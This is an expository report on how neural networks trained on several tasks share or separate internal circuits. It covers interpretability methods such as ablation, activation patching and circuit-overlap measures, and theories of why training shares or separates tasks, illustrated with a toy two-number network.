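# Shared and task-specific circuits in neural networks trained on several tasks

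## What it means for tasks to share parts of a network

An artificial neural network is a set of simple computing elements joined by connections, which training adjusts until the network gives the right outputs. People often train one network to do several tasks. A language model, for example, has to write grammatically and add numbers with one set of connections. Two tasks may use the same parts of the network, separate parts, or a mixture. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, try to find out which of these arrangements training produces and under what conditions.

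In a made-up example, a network receives two whole numbers, x and y, each from 1 to 9. Task A is to report x + y, task B is to say whether x + y exceeds 10, and task C is to say whether x is even. For the inputs 3 and 4, the answers are "7", "no" and "odd"; for 8 and 6, they are "14", "yes" and "even". Tasks A and B both depend on x + y, while task C depends only on x.

### Training one network on several tasks

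Multi-task training means training one network on several tasks at the same time, with examples of the tasks mixed together. This differs from training the network fully on task A before starting on task B.

One common form adds a cue, an extra input that identifies the task. The example network would receive x, y and a signal for A, B or C, and would give one answer at a time. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks this way to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations use the same inputs for the numbers and the same outputs for the answer.

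The other common form gives each task its own output. The example network would then receive only x and y and compute all three answers at once. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) used this arrangement, with one layer of internal units feeding every output. If a unit doesn't help with a task, training can keep the connection from that unit to the task's output small, so that the unit has little effect on it.

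If a network has a separate output for each task, its internal units must hold enough information to answer every task at once. The same units can do different things from one input to the next if a cue specifies which task to perform.

A language model fits neither form exactly. Its basic training has a single objective, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, and nobody supplies a list of tasks. The wording of the prompt acts roughly as a cue. Researchers define tasks afterwards by writing sets of prompts that each exercise one ability. In much of the work surveyed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the set of prompts defines the ability. For example, in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) wrote 500 pairs of inputs for each of ten tasks. One task asks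 for the value of an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3. Another asks the model to spell out the same expression in words, without calculating it. A third gives the model "The keys on the cabinet" and tests whether it prefers "are" to "is" as the next word. Other researchers could have drawn the boundaries between these tasks differently, whereas the designer of the x-and-y network has no such choice.

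### Parts of a network and ways to test them

A unit is a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by the strength of the connection, combines the results, and passes on one number, its activity. Most language models are transformers, which researchers often study in parts larger than a unit. In this report, a component means either an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, or a whole MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position separately.

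A circuit is a small set of units or components, with their connections, that causally accounts for a behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subset of the model that recovers much of its performance on a task, under a stated intervention and scoring method. If the intervention or the scoring method changes, the circuit may change too. The usual search for circuits averages over all the prompts for a task and returns one circuit, which assumes that the model handles all the prompts the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this procedure cannot show whether a model handles half of the prompts one way and half another.

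To test whether a part matters, an experimenter can ablate it, which means switching it off, often by holding its activity at zero or at its average value, and measuring what the network can no longer do. Activation patching is a finer tool. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces a part's activity with its activity from a run on another input, and looks for a change in the output. Suppose the example network is doing task A on 3 and 4, and the experimenter inserts some units' activity from a run on 8 and 6. If the answer changes from 7 to 14, those units carry the total, or at least everything needed to compute it.

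Information does not have to sit in single units. Let p be +1 when x is even and −1 when x is odd, and suppose the network has separate outputs and two internal units with these activities:

u₁ = (x + y) + p

u₂ = (x + y) − p

Half the sum of the two activities is the total, and half their difference is p. For 3 and 4, the activities are 6 and 8, which gives a total of 7 and a p of −1, so x is odd. Each quantity has its own direction in the network's activity rather than its own unit, and a set of such directions spans a subspace. Ablating u₁ breaks all three tasks: the network outputs 4 instead of 7, gives "no" for every case of task B and classifies every x as odd. Changing only the direction for the total can alter the answers to A and B without affecting C.

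A layer of n units can represent many more than n features along different directions, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines as superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) built small networks in which this occurs.

### Three layouts for the same three tasks

Suppose the example network, now with a cue, answers every question correctly. At least three internal layouts could produce these answers, so the answers alone don't determine which one it uses.

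In a *separate* layout, each task has its own units. One group adds x and y and outputs the sum for task A. A second group repeats the addition and compares the sum with 10 for task B. A third group computes whether x is even. Ablating any one group makes the network fail exactly one task.

In a *common-sum* layout, one group of units adds the numbers for both task A and task B. Task A outputs the total directly, while task B passes it through a comparison unit that responds to any total above 10. Task C, parity, still has its own units. Ablating the adding units therefore disrupts A and B but not C, and ablating the comparison unit disrupts only B.

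In a *pooled* layout, the same units serve all three tasks but work differently under each cue. Under the cue for A, their activity represents the total. Under the cue for B, they detect memorised pairs of numbers, and the network does not represent the total anywhere. Memorisation is feasible because only 36 of the 81 possible pairs require a "yes". Under the cue for C, the units detect whether x is even. Ablating them ruins performance on all three tasks.

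Ablating the adder makes both A and B fail, and so does ablating the pool. However, the adder does the same job for both tasks, while the pool does unrelated jobs. Two tasks *share* a part if they both depend on it, whatever it does for each. They *reuse* the part if it also does the same job in both. Tasks A and B reuse the adder in the common-sum layout. In the pooled layout, all three tasks share the pool, but none of them reuses it.

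Patching from one task into another can distinguish the two layouts. The experimenter records the activity of the common part while the network does task A on 8 and 6, then inserts it while the network does task B on 3 and 4. With the common-sum layout, the comparison unit receives 14 and the answer flips from "no" to "yes". With the pooled layout, the inserted activity represents a total, but the rest of the network is set up to read recognised pairs, so there is no reason to expect the right answer. Task B has only two possible answers, so a single flip is weak evidence and the experimenter would need to test many pairs of inputs.

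Whether a part of a network does "the same job" in two tasks depends on how finely one describes the job. The same problem arises in brain research. Bergeron (2010), in *Neural reuse and cognitive homology*, separates a structure's cognitive uses from its workings, the low-level operations that may stay fixed while the uses change. Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2012), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, looked for the workings of one small region in the left frontal lobe that takes part both in awareness of one's fingers and in representing number. They searched published imaging experiments and found 80 tasks that activate the region, spread over cognition, action, perception and emotion. They then listed requirements the tasks had in common, including ordered storage. This method is reasonable, but a description loose enough to cover 80 tasks may be too loose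 to be proved wrong. Similarly, the pool in the example would count as reused if one described it as "a device for classifying numbers".

Whether tasks share parts of a network also depends on the kind of part. All three example tasks read x from the same input, so they trivially share that input under any layout. Csordás and colleagues point out that units can be mere "wires". Two tasks may run through the same units but use different connections into them, and the connections do the computing. A claim of sharing therefore has to specify whether it concerns connections, units, components or subspaces. Deciding how much overlap counts as a lot is a further problem, with its own formulas.

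### Modular wiring and modular function

A network can be modular in structure or in function, and it can have either property without the other. It is structurally modular when its units form groups with many connections within them and few between them. It is functionally modular when different computations depend on parts that an experimenter can disrupt separately.

A network's wiring doesn't necessarily show which tasks share parts. Suppose the example network were wired as two tight clusters, one receiving x and the other y, which met only at the output. Tasks A and B would still need both clusters, and ablating the cluster for x would make all three tasks fail. In a densely connected network where the answers to A and B don't depend on the parity units, parity and addition fail separately even though the wiring shows no grouping.

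Csordás and colleagues raised this objection to earlier work, which had found modules by clustering connections or patterns of activity without making clear whether the clusters corresponded to functions. They instead defined a module as the subset of connections responsible for a chosen function. They then tested whether a network uses different modules for very different functions and the same module wherever an identical function recurs. The common-sum layout has both properties. The separate layout has only the first, because it keeps parity apart from addition but adds the same two numbers with two sets of units. Not everyone would call a network with both properties modular, as discussed later.

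### Where the question came from

The vocabulary of the modern debate comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), a book about human psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Fodor listed nine features of a mental module and required a system to have most of them to an appreciable degree. The most important was informational encapsulation, meaning that a module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes its inputs. Two other features are more relevant to the study of networks. A module breaks down in characteristic ways, so a brain injury may destroy face recognition and leave other abilities intact. It also has a fixed neural architecture, which on a strong reading means circuitry dedicated to that system alone. Anderson's *Neural reuse* (2010) argued against such dedicated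 circuitry, holding that neural circuits commonly acquire new uses, often without losing the old ones.

Early work on this question in artificial networks used two visual tasks, identifying an object ("what") and locating it ("where"). Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn studied these tasks in 1989 in a computational investigation of why the brain handles them in separate visual systems. Jacobs, Jordan and Barto gave the same tasks to a modular network in 1991. *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, by Jacobs and Jordan, describes a later version in which one of nine objects appears at one of nine places on a simulated retina, and a cue names the task. Three "expert" networks of different sizes compete to learn the examples, and a further network sets how much weight each expert's answer gets. One large expert could have learned both tasks, but training always gave the "what" task to a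 larger expert and the "where" task to the smallest. The smallest expert had no hidden units (units between input and output), and the "where" task was simple enough to need none. The designers had built the experts as separate networks from the start, so training determined only which expert learned which task. The result does not show whether an undivided network would split itself.

Caruana was interested in the benefits of not splitting. One of his networks learned to steer from a simulated strip of road 32 pixels wide, and had eight extra outputs for things such as the position of the road's edges and the number of lanes. It received the same road images as networks trained only on steering, but its steering error was about 16% lower than that of the best single-task networks and about 28% lower than their average. He attributed the gain to the shared layer of internal units, where features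 that develop for one task become available to another. His direct evidence was the error rates, which do not by themselves show which units two tasks share or what those units do.

### Why it matters to interpretability

Explaining even one circuit in a language model takes a lot of work, and the result covers only one narrow behaviour. In the worst case, described by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, a model would handle every task in a different way, and having a circuit for each task would leave researchers no better off than having the full model. Researchers hope to find something like the common-sum layout on a large scale, where anyone who has explained the adder for task A already understands most of task B.

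Even if two tasks share parts of a network, explaining one may not help explain the other. In the pooled layout, tasks A and B use exactly the same units, but a complete account of how the pool adds would not help explain how it recognises memorised pairs. Separate parts are useful when somebody wants to change a network because, as Csordás and colleagues note, altering the connections behind one function leaves the others intact.

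Whether tasks appear to share parts of the same model can also depend on how finely its circuits are described. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits across six tasks and five language models. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks have most of their components in common, whether or not the tasks are related, but those made of individual MLP neurons overlap only between closely related tasks.

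## How shared and task-specific parts are measured

Researchers measure sharing in several ways, and the easier ones support weaker claims. Recording activity can show only that a part is active during two tasks. An experimenter has to intervene on the network to show that the part does the same job in both.

### Comparing activity

The simplest method is to record every unit while the network does each task. If Var_A is the variance of a unit's activity across the inputs for task A, and Var_B its variance across the inputs for task B, the unit's fractional task variance is

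FTV = (Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B)

In 2019, Yang and colleagues introduced a measure for recurrent networks, which carry activity forward from one moment to the next. It compares how much each unit's activity varies during two tasks. A unit that varies only during task A scores +1, one that varies only during task B scores −1, and one that varies equally in both scores 0. If all the units score near +1 or −1, each task appears to have its own units.

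A related measure compares directions instead of units. Principal component analysis finds the k perpendicular directions along which activity varies most during each task. These directions, scaled to length 1, form the columns of a matrix U_A for task A and U_B for task B. The overlap between the subspaces they span is the sum of the squared entries of U_AᵀU_B, divided by k. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a network of n units, two random k-dimensional subspaces have an average overlap of k/n, which is 0.1 for ten directions in a network of a hundred units.

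Neither measure shows what a task depends on. Suppose one unit in the x-and-y network carries x + y under the cue for task A, and p, the +1 or −1 that marks parity, under the cue for task C. Over the 81 possible pairs, the total has a variance of 13.3 and p has a variance of 0.99, so the unit's FTV is 0.86. This suggests that the unit is specific to task A, but task C fails without it. The opposite error can occur if units that add x and y also compute the total under the cue for task C, where nothing uses it. Their FTV would be 0, which would suggest that tasks A and C share them.

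This problem occurs in trained networks too. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks. One task requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another requires judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks whose units use the tanh function, which keeps activity between −1 and 1, they used FTV to select units for each of these two tasks and then ablated them. Damage to the task the units weren't selected for was large enough to hide any selective effect, and the index of double dissociation was 0.00. Ablating learned combinations of units did separate the tasks.

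### Finding a circuit with edge attribution patching

Measuring circuit overlap requires a circuit for each task. Several language-model studies find these circuits using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). An edge is a connection from one component to a later one.

The experimenter starts with a clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and a corrupted prompt that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". A score m measures the behaviour, for instance the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. To test an edge from u to v directly, the experimenter patches the signal from u to v from the corrupted run into the clean one and records the change in m. This takes a separate run for every edge, which is too slow in a large model.

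Plain edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the change instead:

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · gᵥ

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's activity on the clean and corrupted prompts, and gᵥ is the gradient, the rate at which m changes as the input to v changes. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to compute these values for every edge. The estimate fails if m is flat at the clean prompt, because the gradient there is close to zero even when a large change in v's input would affect m.

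An example from task B in the common-sum layout has 8 and 6 as the clean pair and 3 and 4 as the corrupted pair. Suppose the comparison unit outputs 0 for totals up to 9, rises evenly to 1 at a total of 12, and stays at 1 above that, and that the network answers "yes" whenever this output exceeds one half. Replacing the total of 14 with 7 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect of the edge into the comparison unit is −1. Plain EAP misses this edge because it multiplies the change in the total, −7, by the slope of the output at 14, which is 0, and so estimates an effect of 0.

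EAP-IG averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs. With the usual five steps, the blends have totals of 7, 8.4, 9.8, 11.2 and 12.6. The gradient is 1/3 at 9.8 and 11.2 and zero at the others, so the average is 2/15. The score is −7 × 2/15, or about −0.93, which is close to the true effect.

The experimenter then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores, to include edges that work against the right answer, and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Kisako and colleagues kept the top 2.5% in their main analysis. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, kept the smallest set that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. Csordás and colleagues instead trained an on/off mask over the connections.

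EAP-IG ranks edges better than it estimates the size of their effects, which is partly why researchers usually compare lists of edges rather than scores. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that the method also needs a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one. The choice of corrupted prompt affects which edges are included in the circuit, because an edge that carries the same signal on both prompts scores zero, however much the task depends on it. In the arithmetic task that Hanna and colleagues used, corrupted problems keep the operator and change the numbers, so the circuit for addition would exclude an edge that carries only the plus sign.

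### Overlap between two circuits

The most common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 30 heads each with 20 heads in common have a Jaccard index of 20/40, or 0.5.

The Jaccard index cannot be high when two circuits differ greatly in size. In Hanna and colleagues' study, the circuit for matching verbs to their subjects contained 0.71% of a model's edges on average, and the circuit for recalling the colours of listed objects contained 3.00%. At those sizes, the index could not exceed 0.24 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. Recall, which divides the overlap by the size of one chosen circuit, would show this containment if the smaller circuit were chosen. However, a large circuit tends to have high recall of any small one.

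The index also counts every edge equally. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few edges with large effects may support several tasks. If so, two circuits could have little overlap and still depend on the same mechanism.

Researchers have often judged whether an overlap is large by comparing it with the overlap expected by chance. GPT-2 Medium, a language model from OpenAI, has 24 layers of 16 attention heads, or 384 in total. Two circuits of 30 heads drawn at random would share an average of 30 × 30 / 384, or about 2.3 heads, for a Jaccard index of about 0.04. Under the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, about one in 200 such pairs would share seven or more heads, and about one in 50,000 would share ten or more.

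This baseline is too easy to beat. Suppose every task in the model needs the same ten heads, perhaps because they track position in the text, and the other 20 heads in each circuit are drawn at random from the remaining 374. Two such circuits share about 11 heads. Under the uniform baseline, an overlap that large has a probability of about one in 500,000, even though the two tasks share only what every task needs.

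Real circuits have such a set of shared components. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit in a model included all of that model's MLP blocks. The overlap between two circuits was typically small, with a median Jaccard index of 0.11, but nearly all overlaps were significantly above uniform chance. Comparing overlap with uniform chance therefore cannot identify which tasks are related.

Circuits for unrelated tasks are a better baseline for overlap than heads picked uniformly at random. If two unrelated tasks share 11 heads and two related tasks share 20, only the extra nine are evidence of a special relationship. Merullo and colleagues reported a 78% overlap in heads for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, but by itself this shows only that the two circuits share more heads than they would by chance.

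All the circuits in such a comparison should come from one method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while circuits found by EAP-IG and another attribution method for the same task had an index of only 0.23. The prompts should also be as similar as possible, because two tasks may share heads that only process a common format. The spelling-out task of Kisako and colleagues is a good control because it uses the same kind of expressions as their calculation task.

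### Running one task on another task's circuit

Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit found for task B can perform task A. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the circuit for task B and keep only the list of its edges.
2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt for task A and record what every edge carries.
3. Run the model on the matching clean prompt for task A. Leave the edges in B's circuit alone, and replace what every other edge carries with the recording from step 2.
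4. Measure the score for task A and place it on a scale from the corrupted result to the clean one.

The formula for one pair of prompts is

F(A, B) = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

and the experimenter averages over the prompts for task A. If the score is 4 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 0.5 with only B's circuit left intact, F is 3.5/7, or 0.5. No activity from task B enters the calculation.

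Unlike the Jaccard index, F reflects how much each edge matters to the task. If B's circuit lacks one edge that is vital to task A, F falls sharply, but the Jaccard index barely changes. Hanna and colleagues therefore consider F the better guide to whether two mechanisms are similar.

The same sensitivity can hide reuse. In the common-sum layout, task A's circuit runs from the adding units straight to the output, and task B's runs from the same adding units through the comparison unit. When the network does task A on B's circuit, the edge from the adding units to the output carries the corrupted total, so F is 0. When it does task B on A's circuit, the edge from the adding units to the comparison unit carries the corrupted total, so F is again 0. Both tasks use all the adding units, but each circuit lacks the edge that carries the total onward in the other. If the circuits were lists of units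 instead of edges, F would be 1 for task A on B's circuit and still 0 for task B on A's.

The pooled layout produces the opposite error. If circuits are defined as sets of units, each task's circuit is the whole pool, so every task runs perfectly on every other task's circuit, even though the pool performs a different computation for each task.

Circuit size also affects the scores. When Kisako and colleagues gave every task a circuit of the same size, one model could do calculations fairly well on the circuit for spelling out expressions. The effect shrank when they used the smallest adequate circuit for each task, probably because the fixed-size circuit had included edges that spelling out didn't need. They also warn that small denominators inflate the scores. A denominator can be small when the clean and corrupted results are close together, or when a researcher divides F(A, B) by a low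 F(A, A), the score of task A on its own circuit.

### Ablating each circuit and testing every task

Ablation shows whether a task needs a circuit while the rest of the network keeps working. The experimenter ablates each task's circuit in turn and tests every task each time, which gives a matrix of accuracy losses. In the notation of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, slightly simplified,

Δ(A, B) = accuracy on A when intact − accuracy on A with B's circuit ablated

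The specificity gap for task A is Δ(A, A) minus the average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks. A gap near zero means that ablating A's own circuit harms performance on A about as much as ablating another task's circuit does on average.

The table below gives invented results for the x-and-y network. In this example, when the network fails at a task, it always gives that task's most common answer: 10 for task A, "no" for task B and "odd" for task C. Those answers are right for 9, 45 and 45 of the 81 pairs, so accuracy can fall by at most 89, 44 and 44 percentage points.

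| Layout | Parts ablated | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | A's circuit | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate | B's circuit | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| Separate | C's circuit | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Common-sum | A's circuit (adding units) | 89 | 44 | 0 |
| Common-sum | B's circuit (adding units and comparison unit) | 89 | 44 | 0 |
| Common-sum | Comparison unit alone | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| Common-sum | C's circuit (parity units) | 0 | 0 | 44 |
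| Pooled | Any task's circuit (the pool) | 89 | 44 | 44 |

The specificity gaps for tasks A, B and C are 89, 44 and 44 points in the separate layout, about 44, 22 and 44 in the common-sum layout, and zero in the pooled layout. The full matrix is more informative than the gaps because different patterns of damage can produce the same gap. Task A's gap of 44 in the common-sum layout is the average for one circuit that ruins the task and one that doesn't affect it, but two circuits that each did half the damage would give the same figure. The losses also have different ceilings, so comparing numbers within a column is safer than comparing them across a row.

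Two tasks show a double dissociation when ablating one part of the network harms only the first task and ablating another part harms only the second. In the common-sum layout, tasks A and C show this pattern, because ablating the adding units harms A but not C, and ablating the parity units harms C but not A. Tasks A and B show only half of it, because ablating the comparison unit harms B alone, but no ablation harms A alone. A one-way result is weaker evidence of separate parts, since B might just be more fragile than A.

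Ablating almost any part of a real network lowers accuracy somewhat, so researchers also ablate randomly chosen parts as a control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes these parts from outside the circuit and matches the circuit's size and its mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used prompts made of repeated symbols to choose eight attention heads in the language model Pythia-410M, and matched random sets of heads to them layer by layer. They gave the model sets of 16 short reports and asked whether more of the reports supported one state of affairs than another. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the random sets.

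A control drawn from outside the circuit has the same weakness as the uniform baseline for overlap. If the circuit includes the parts that every task needs, the control leaves them out, so ablating the circuit will do more damage than ablating the control even if nothing in the circuit is specific to the task. The specificity gap avoids this problem because it compares circuits that can all contain those parts.

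A gap near zero is still ambiguous, because ablating each circuit may do equal harm, as with the pool, or no harm at all. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, one task was to complete sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with the right name. Ablating that task's circuit of individual neurons left accuracy unchanged. This can happen when a network has spare copies of a computation. For example, if it computes the total twice and either copy is enough, ablating one doesn't lower accuracy.

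Ablation can also cause damage largely unrelated to the task. Hanna and colleagues point out that holding activity at zero may put the network in a state it never normally enters. Some neurons are up to 20 times as active as others in their layer, and even rounding their values can severely impair a model. Holding activity at its average disrupts the network less. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its ablations this way, and for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy losses correlated at 0.97 with the original losses.

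An experimenter can also ablate a direction instead of a unit. In the earlier two-unit example, the inputs 3 and 4 produce activities of 6 and 8. Holding the total at its average, 10, changes these activities to 9 and 11 and leaves the parity signal at −1.

Even a clean matrix cannot show that two tasks reuse the same computation. If a pool served only A and B but did an unrelated job for each, ablating it would lower the scores by the same 89, 44 and 0 points as ablating the adder.

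### Testing whether a part does the same job

To show that a part is reused across two tasks, an experimenter must establish that it responds to the same things and has the same effects in both tasks. Patching can test both conditions.

In the common-sum layout, the adding units should respond to the total, not to the numbers being added. Swapping their activity between a run on 2 and 9 and a run on 5 and 6, which both total 11, should therefore change nothing under either cue. To test the units' effects, the experimenter can patch their activity from task A into task B. The inserted total should then determine the answer.

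The experimenter has to count successes carefully, because a network that ignored the patch would still give the predicted answer whenever the original and inserted totals fall on the same side of the threshold. This happens in 51% of random pairings of inputs. The patch should flip the answer when the totals fall on opposite sides and leave it unchanged when they fall on the same side. A patch that merely disrupted the network might produce some of the flips, but it would probably also change answers that should stay the same.

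If the output is a graded score, the size of the change provides a stricter test. Li and colleagues use the formula

match = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|

where Δ is the normal difference in output between two conditions and Γ is the change that patching produces. If Δ is 2, a patch that shifts the output by 1.5 scores 0.75, and one that overshoots to 3 scores 0.5. They patch in both directions and report each result as well as the average, which could hide a weak direction.

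Their study also tests for sharing without testing for reuse. The heads they had chosen using strings of symbols also mattered for the written reports. But when they patched those heads in the reports task, they inserted activity from other reports, not from the symbols. This supports the claim that both tasks depend on the heads, but it doesn't show that the heads' activity means the same thing in both.

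A successful patch doesn't prove that the network relies on the patched part. Inserting activity there can change the answer even if other parts would keep it right after an ablation. Li and colleagues therefore use both patching and ablation.

A failed patch doesn't rule out reuse either. Suppose the adding units in the x-and-y network carry the total under the cue for task A and twice the total under the cue for task B, and the comparison unit corrects for the doubling. Activity for a total of 14, copied from task A into task B, would then count as a 7, and the answer would be "no". Most people would say that the units add in both tasks but encode the total differently. The experimenter could make the patch work by doubling the activity before inserting it. But allowing such translations makes the test easier to pass, and a flexible enough translation could turn the pool's code for a total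 into its code for a memorised pair. In recurrent networks, researchers can also look for a common job by gradually changing one task's cue into another's and tracing how the states in which activity settles change.

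## Theory of when training shares or separates tasks

The separate, common-sum and pooled layouts all solve the x-and-y tasks, so if training tends to produce one of them, something other than the final error must favour it. Theorists have proposed several influences: sharing can speed up learning, tasks can interfere with each other, some tasks require different responses to the same input, and training can penalise activity. Each proposal relies on a simplified network, which limits how widely it applies.

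### Shared pathways learn faster

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) studied gated deep linear networks in *The Neural Race Reduction*. Each unit in a linear network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, so adding layers doesn't let the network compute anything new. Gates remove this limit by switching units or connections on or off for each example, so different examples pass through different linear networks. The experimenter sets the gates in advance, and training adjusts only the weights.

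In their main case, a network has M banks of inputs and M banks of outputs. Each task is to take the pattern at one input bank and produce the matching pattern at one output bank, which makes M² tasks. The signal passes through input weights, hidden weights and output weights. Every task could have its own hidden pathway, or all of them could use the same one. If P is the number of tasks that use one hidden pathway, learning follows

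τ dB₁/dt = (√P / M²) B₁B₂ (S − B₁²B₂D)

τ dB₂/dt = (P / M²) B₁² (S − B₁²B₂D)

for each independent pattern in the data. B₁ is the strength of the input weights and of the output weights, which start out equal, and B₂ is the strength of the hidden weights. S is the strength of the relationship between input and output in the data, D is the variance of the input, and τ sets the time scale. The bracket represents the remaining error, which reaches zero when B₁²B₂ equals S/D. P appears only outside the bracket, so sharing changes how fast the network learns but not what it finally outputs. A shared pathway learns faster because every task that uses it also trains it.

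For example, suppose M is 10, giving 100 tasks, S, D and τ are 1, and B₁ and B₂ both start at 0.2. With a dedicated pathway for each task (P = 1), B₂ initially grows at 0.0004 per unit of time. With one pathway for all the tasks (P = 100), it grows at 0.04. The shared pathway is halfway to the correct output after about 17 units of time, while the dedicated pathways take about 413. At time 17, a dedicated pathway still produces less than 1% of the correct output.

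If one network contains both shared and dedicated pathways, they compete to reduce the same error, which is the "race" in the paper's title. The shared pathway removes most of the error before the dedicated ones have grown, so little is left to train them.

Saxe and colleagues tested for sharing by training each input bank with only some of the output banks. A network with a common internal code should also handle the untrained pairs, because each input bank already feeds into the code and each output bank reads from it. In their simulations, networks did this reliably once training covered about 40% of the pairs. They found a similar threshold with 10,000 tasks made by scrambling the pixels and labels of handwritten digits.

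The result depends on small initial weights. Networks with large initial weights still learned the trained pairs, but they kept a different random code for each input bank and failed on untrained pairs. Researchers call this "lazy" learning, because the initial random connections already provide enough features to solve the tasks and training barely changes them. In "rich" learning, training reorganises the internal activity.

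The equations also assume that all the tasks apply the same mapping, so one pathway can do them all perfectly. Some tasks require different mappings. For example, a network might receive two numbers, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and have to report a under one cue and b under another. A single linear pathway that is always on learns to output the average of the two, which leaves half the variance in the correct answers unexplained. Two pathways, each gated on by one cue, solve the task exactly. Learning speed can therefore favour sharing only where a shared pathway can do the tasks.

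### Interference between tasks

A shared part can also keep a network from doing two tasks at once. Suppose a network with the common-sum layout receives two pairs of numbers at once, 3 and 4 for task A and 8 and 6 for task B. Its only adder would receive all four numbers and output 21. A network with a separate adder for each task could answer "7" and "yes" at the same time. Sebastian Musslick and colleagues describe a trade-off in which shared representations allow fast learning but limit a network's ability to perform tasks simultaneously.

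This conflict occurs only if the tasks need the shared part to hold different values at the same time. If tasks A and B both need the total of 3 and 4, the shared part can hold that total for both. The trade-off also doesn't affect the training error when a network performs only one task at a time, as in the cued networks of Csordás and colleagues. It limits what the trained network could do, but gives training no reason to separate the tasks.

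Tasks can interfere during learning even if the network performs them separately. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, analysed bifurcations, which are points in training where a recurrent network's behaviour changes abruptly, for instance when one resting state splits into two. Near a bifurcation, a small change in the weights can have a very large effect on activity, almost all of it in one direction.

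Let g₁ and g₂ be the rates at which the errors on two subtasks rise as activity moves in that direction. Training on both subtasks moves activity by an amount proportional to −(g₁ + g₂). The two errors then change in proportion to

−g₁(g₁ + g₂) and −g₂(g₁ + g₂)

If g₁ is 3 and g₂ is −1, the changes are −6 and +2, so the first subtask improves while the second gets worse. If g₁ and g₂ have the same sign, both improve. Hazelden and Shea-Brown tested this rule on a network that had to learn both a fixed point and a repeating orbit. The rule predicted the direction of the main changes in error near isolated bifurcations. The analysis covers only these brief periods of training. It can explain why one task gets worse while the network learns another, but it can't predict whether the network will end up with separate parts for them.

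### Many tasks about a few variables

Tasks may share an internal code simply because they depend on the same few facts about the input. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) generated stimuli from five underlying variables and converted the variables into a tangled code with about 190 dimensions, in which only about 4% of the units were active for any given stimulus. They then trained a second network on this code to perform a number of yes-or-no tasks. Each task was to decide which side of a randomly placed flat boundary a stimulus fell on in the space of the five variables.

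After training, they fitted a linear classifier to the activity in the network's last internal layer. The classifier learned a new yes-or-no distinction from stimuli in only half of the space, and they tested it on the other half. It can succeed only if the layer represents the distinction similarly in both halves, and they call such a representation "abstract". With one training task, the layer's activity collapsed onto a single line. With two, an abstract two-dimensional representation began to form. The representation became fully abstract when there were at least as many tasks as variables.

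A count of directions suggests why. Each task requires the layer to represent one direction in the space of variables, the one that crosses the task's boundary. Five random directions are normally enough to specify all five variables, so a sixth task doesn't require the layer to represent anything new. In the x-and-y network, the tasks could be to decide whether x exceeds 5, whether y exceeds 5, whether x exceeds y and whether x + y exceeds 10. A layer that represents x and y along two directions can serve all four. The tasks then reuse a subspace, because each direction carries the same variable for every task.

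Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, found that a network trained on complex behaviour, such as responses that depend on context, develops specialised groups of units only when the network's input is low-dimensional. These groups form without any constraints on the wiring.

The task of reporting a under one cue and b under the other can illustrate this. Let c be +1 under the first cue and −1 under the second, and give the network two hidden units:

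h₁ = max(0, a + c)

h₂ = max(0, b − c)

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1. Under the first cue, h₂ is zero and the output is a. Under the second, h₁ is zero and the output is b, so each unit contributes to the output in only one task. The input has only three dimensions, so the hidden units have to combine the numbers with the cue. If the input contained a unit for every combination of a, b and c, suitable output weights alone could produce the right answer, and the hidden units would not have to specialise.

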